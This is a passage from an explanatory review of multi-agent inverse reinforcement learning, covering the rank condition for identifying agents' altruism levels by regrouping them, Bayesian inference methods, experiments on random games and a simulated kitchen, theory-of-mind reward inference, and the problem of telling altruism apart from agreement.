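In the first explanation, Eva is considerate, Finn is selfish and Gus chooses news partly to annoy the others. In the second, all three prefer news, Eva and Finn play music out of spite, and Gus is considerate. If the first explanation is true, adding a third station rules out the second unless the colleagues' preferences for the new station follow the same 1 : 2 : −1 pattern. Regrouping therefore works best when the agents also face a variety of choices.

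### The rank condition

The radio example assumes that pressing a button brings no reward in itself. Villin and Dimitrakakis do not assume this, so they also have to separate immediate rewards from future ones. At a quantal response equilibrium, agent $i$'s policy in group $g$ satisfies

$$\tfrac1\beta\log\pi_{g,i}(a\mid s)=r_i(s,a)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\bar r_{g,k}(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{g,a}(s'\mid s)\,V_{g,i}(s')-V_{g,i}(s).$$

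Here $\bar r_{g,k}$ is agent $k$'s intrinsic reward averaged over its own actions, and $P_{g,a}$ gives the transitions when agent $i$ takes action $a$ and the others follow their policies. With one group, the long-run values $V_{g,i}$ leave one free number per agent and state, as they do for a single noisy agent, even if the analyst knows the altruism levels.

A second group $g'$ has different partners, so the same action may lead to different states. The intrinsic reward $r_i$ has to explain the agent's behaviour in both groups. To check that the groups differ enough, the analyst writes one block for each action,

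$$\big(\,I-\gamma P_{g,a}\quad I-\gamma P_{g',a}\,\big),$$

and stacks the blocks. The rank condition requires the resulting matrix to have rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This is the highest rank possible, since adding a constant to the values in one group and subtracting it in the other always cancels out. If the change of partner makes no difference to where the agent's actions lead, the two halves of each block are identical and the rank is at most $|S|$.

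For a selfish agent, two groups that satisfy the condition determine the intrinsic reward up to a constant. If an agent cares about others, its reward is also ambiguous because a change in its own reward can offset a change in theirs. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore require every agent to appear in two such groups. This requires only one extra agent and three groups, which for a two-player game are the three possible pairs of three agents.

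Their main theorem states that, for $n+1$ agents, this condition is both necessary and sufficient to determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The analyst could then learn as much about the rewards as if the altruism levels were known. But the theorem has exceptions. Adding the same function of the state, $x(s)$, to every agent's intrinsic reward changes agent $i$'s total reward by $(1+\lambda_i)\,x(s)$, which is zero when $\lambda_i=-1$. If every agent has $\lambda_i=-1$, their behaviour therefore stays the same in every possible group, whether or not the rank condition holds. In the radio example, the log-odds would be $m_i-m_j$, so the analyst could learn who likes music more but not whether anyone likes it.

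Altruism also cannot be detected if the partners' average rewards are the same in every state, because the agent cannot help or harm them. The proof misses such cases partly because it assumes that these averages vary. The proof also checks separately whether the agent's values, its own reward or the others' rewards could offset a change in altruism, and then rules out any combination of them. The result is a good guide to typical games, but an analyst who suspects pure rivalry should not rely on it.

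### Two Bayesian methods

Checking the rank condition is difficult with noisy data, so Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian inference. Both their methods start with a prior over rewards and altruism levels and require a known model of how actions change the state.

The direct method calculates the quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and asks how likely the recorded actions would be. This is slow, because every new candidate requires another equilibrium. The policy-oriented method first infers which policies could have produced the recordings. It then gives a candidate $\mathbf R$ more weight if those policies would be nearly optimal under it:

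$$P(\mathbf R\mid\boldsymbol\pi,\beta)\;\propto\;P(\mathbf R)\,e^{-c\,\Delta_{\mathbf R,\beta}(\boldsymbol\pi)} .$$

The gap $\Delta$ measures how far the policies are from equilibrium, and $c$ sets how strictly the method penalises it. One version, the best-response gap, uses the most that any agent could gain by deviating. Another, the soft-response gap, compares each agent's policy with the logit response to the others:

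$$\Delta_{\mathbf R,\beta}(\boldsymbol\pi)=\max_i\sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot\mid s;\beta)\big).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the logit response and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This version needs only the values of the current policies, so it is much faster. The policy-oriented method still measures mistakes as departures from an equilibrium, although Villin and Dimitrakakis present it as free of assumptions about rationality. It allows for imperfect play but does not explain why agents make mistakes.

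### Random games

The main experiment used random three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents could form four different groups of three, and each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. The comparison methods were MA-AIRL, which trains imitators against discriminators, and Haynam and colleagues' MAMQL, which learns values averaged over the other agents' actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave both of these methods the altruism formula and the true $\beta$, but data from only one group.

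| Method | Groups | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, soft-response gap | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Policy-oriented, soft-response gap | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| Policy-oriented, best-response gap | 4 | 0.392 | 0.338 |
| Policy-oriented, best-response gap | 1 | 1.431 | 1.003 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 |
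| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 |

These are squared errors, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. The paper's heading for the last column adds a factor of a thousand that does not fit this scale, so only comparisons within that column are reliable. If the true altruism levels were spread evenly over the permitted range from −5 to 5, calling every agent selfish would score 0.5, which is better than both MAMQL and MA-AIRL. The best method's score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in the altruism level.

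Regrouping reduced the best method's altruism error by a factor of 15. But the direct method did almost as well with one group as with four, although the theory shows that one group leaves many rewards possible. This is probably because every true intrinsic reward was exactly 0 or 1, the limits that the methods placed on rewards. Most alternative rewards would exceed those limits somewhere, so the limits help identify the true ones.

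In four-player games with 16 states, the direct method was less reliable and got worse with more data. Six agents could form 15 groups of four, and using five of these groups was enough to reduce the ambiguity substantially. With a fixed number of recordings, adding more groups left less data on each. The methods also depend on the prior. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards nearly flat, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses.

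### Antisocial chefs

A second experiment simulated a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Three chefs worked in pairs. The first valued delivering soup, the second valued both cooking and delivering it, and the third valued cooking it. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Each method learned from 1,000 recordings of either one pair or all three pairs.

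Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and an altruism level they chose, from −8 to 8. They compared it with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards. In the table, "partner's policy" is the difference between the two partners' behaviour, and "chef's value" is the difference in how well the remaining chef did with each.

| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Partner's policy | Chef's value |
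|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

This experiment did not include MA-AIRL, and the direct method was too slow to run. With three pairs, the AI partner was almost as helpful or harmful as intended at every altruism level, although the method's data included no helpful chef. With MAMQL's rewards, raising the AI's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse. An AI that tries to help may get in the way if it is wrong about what the chef wants.

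The altruism column is less impressive than it looks. If random guessing means drawing a level between −5 and 5, an analyst who called every chef selfish would have an error of about 0.0025, lower than that of any method in the table. The evidence for regrouping in this experiment therefore comes from the other three columns.

### When the assumptions fail

In both experiments the agents behaved exactly as the model assumes. In particular, they knew each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this assumption reasonable for people who know each other, and note that agents without this knowledge would change their behaviour as they learned.

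A mistaken belief about another agent's preferences can make altruism look like spite. Suppose Eva values music by 1 and has an altruism level of 0.5, but wrongly thinks that Finn prefers news by 2. Her log-odds of choosing music are then 0 with Finn and still 0.5 with Gus. An analyst who knows that Finn actually likes music will conclude that Eva avoids it because he likes it, and infer an altruism level of about −0.17.

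The model also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards every partner. Regrouping relies on this assumption, because it changes the partner while the altruism level stays fixed. Suppose Eva cares about Finn at a level of 0.5 but is indifferent to Gus. Her log-odds are 2 with Finn and 1 with Gus. Given the others' tastes, a single altruism level of one third and a taste for music of four thirds fit these observations perfectly, but both values are wrong. More stations could reveal the error, because the same altruism level would have to fit all her choices.

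Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the quantal response equilibrium is unique, which is false for many games. The identification argument works without this assumption, since its equation holds at whichever equilibrium the agents have reached. The direct method requires it, because if a candidate game has several equilibria, the algorithm may calculate a different one from the agents' and reject the true rewards. The soft-response gap avoids this problem because it is measured on the observed policies themselves.

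### Teammates who infer each other's goals

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop the assumption that agents know each other's rewards. In their method, MIRL-ToM, agents learn about their teammates during the task. The analyst supplies a list of candidate reward profiles and reconstructs what an observer would have believed after each action:

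$$b'(m)\;\propto\;P(a\mid m)\,b(m),$$

where $b(m)$ is the probability of profile $m$ before the action $a$. The method then infers one agent's reward at a time. It simulates the teammate according to these changing beliefs and adjusts the agent's reward weights until the simulated behaviour matches the recordings.

The experiment was a simulated search-and-rescue task with a medic and an explorer. The medic could treat victims and call for help, while the explorer mainly searched. Evacuating a victim required both of them at the same place and time. Wu and colleagues recorded 16 runs of 25 steps, in which the agents knew each other's true rewards, and then tried different assumptions about what each believed. These are the weights they inferred for the explorer:

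| | True reward | Knows the medic's reward | True reward among the candidates | True reward not among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the medic when called | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Difference in behaviour from the recordings | 2.25 | 3.06 | 2.13 | 1.26 |

The last row adds up the differences in how often each feature of the reward occurred. Even the true rewards score 2.25, because the simulated runs vary by chance. All the inferred rewards reproduce the explorer's behaviour about as well as the true ones, but they imply different reasons for why it goes to the medic. The inferred weight for the explorer's helpfulness is 0.01, 0.26 or 0.62, depending on the assumed beliefs.

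The medic's inferred weights varied less between conditions but were consistently wrong. Evacuating victims had a true weight of 0.63 and inferred weights of 0.25 to 0.28. Waiting had a true weight of 0.03 and inferred weights of 0.23 to 0.27.

When Wu and colleagues assumed that each agent believed the other had the opposite of its true goals, the weights did not converge. Under that assumption, each agent would expect to evacuate no one, but in the recordings they evacuated victims together. The failure to converge is useful because it shows that the assumed beliefs are wrong.

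In a final test, the simulated agents started out uncertain and learned about each other. The method reproduced their behaviour with differences of 2.55 for the medic and 2.63 for the explorer, close to the chance variation in the earlier test. Wu and colleagues do not report the inferred weights, so this test shows only that the method can imitate such a team. They also built the candidate profiles from the true rewards, which an analyst of human teams could not do. They suggest adding each round's inferred rewards to the list of candidates and repeating until nothing changes, but the final result could still be wrong if the initial list is poor.

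### Altruism or agreement

The four methods leave different things unknown:

| Method | Utilities | Link between the agents | Agents' beliefs about each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | known | inferred team structure | assumed, with limited reasoning |
| Schwarting and colleagues | learned beforehand | inferred weight on the other's reward | correct |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | inferred | inferred altruism level | correct |
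| Wu and colleagues | inferred | assumed separate choices, with rewards for helping | inferred from a list |

None of them compares altruism with agreement while the utilities are unknown. An analyst could add both explanations to one Bayesian model, where

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{altruism}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{agreement})}{P(\text{altruism})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{agreement})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{altruism})} .$$

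If both explanations predict the same behaviour, the last fraction is 1 and the data do not change the analyst's relative confidence in them. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma when the players never make mistakes and both have altruism levels above two thirds.

If the analyst knows the payoffs, the agents' mistakes can help reveal whether they coordinate. Suppose a team chooses among the four joint outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma with a noise parameter of 1, so that outcomes with a higher total payoff are more likely. Both players defect in 1% of rounds. If two players with an altruism level of 1 choose separately with the same noise, both defect in 4% of rounds. A few hundred rounds would usually be enough to tell the team from the altruists. But if the payoffs are unknown, the analyst can find totals that make the team model fit any pattern of joint choices, including the altruists'.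 The posterior may still favour one explanation, but this will depend on which utilities the prior makes likely.

Regrouping appears more promising, because an agent's altruism stays the same whoever it works with, while an agreement applies only to those who made it. Suppose all three colleagues are selfish, with the tastes of the first explanation, but Eva and Finn have agreed to choose whatever is best for the two of them together. When they work together, each has log-odds of 3 of choosing music. With Gus, Eva's are 1 and Finn's are 2, while Gus's are −1 with either of them. The altruism model can fit all six numbers exactly. It gives Eva an altruism level of 0.59 and Finn 0.39, although neither cares about anyone else.

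With more stations, a single altruism level for each person would usually fail to fit, and the analyst could reject it. The analyst could then let altruism depend on the partner, but if Eva and Finn were friends who cared about each other at a level of 1 and not at all about Gus, they would choose exactly as they do under the agreement, however many stations there were. To distinguish friendship from an agreement, the analyst would need a situation where they lead to different choices, such as a stag hunt in which friends who cannot talk might each expect the other to hunt hare.
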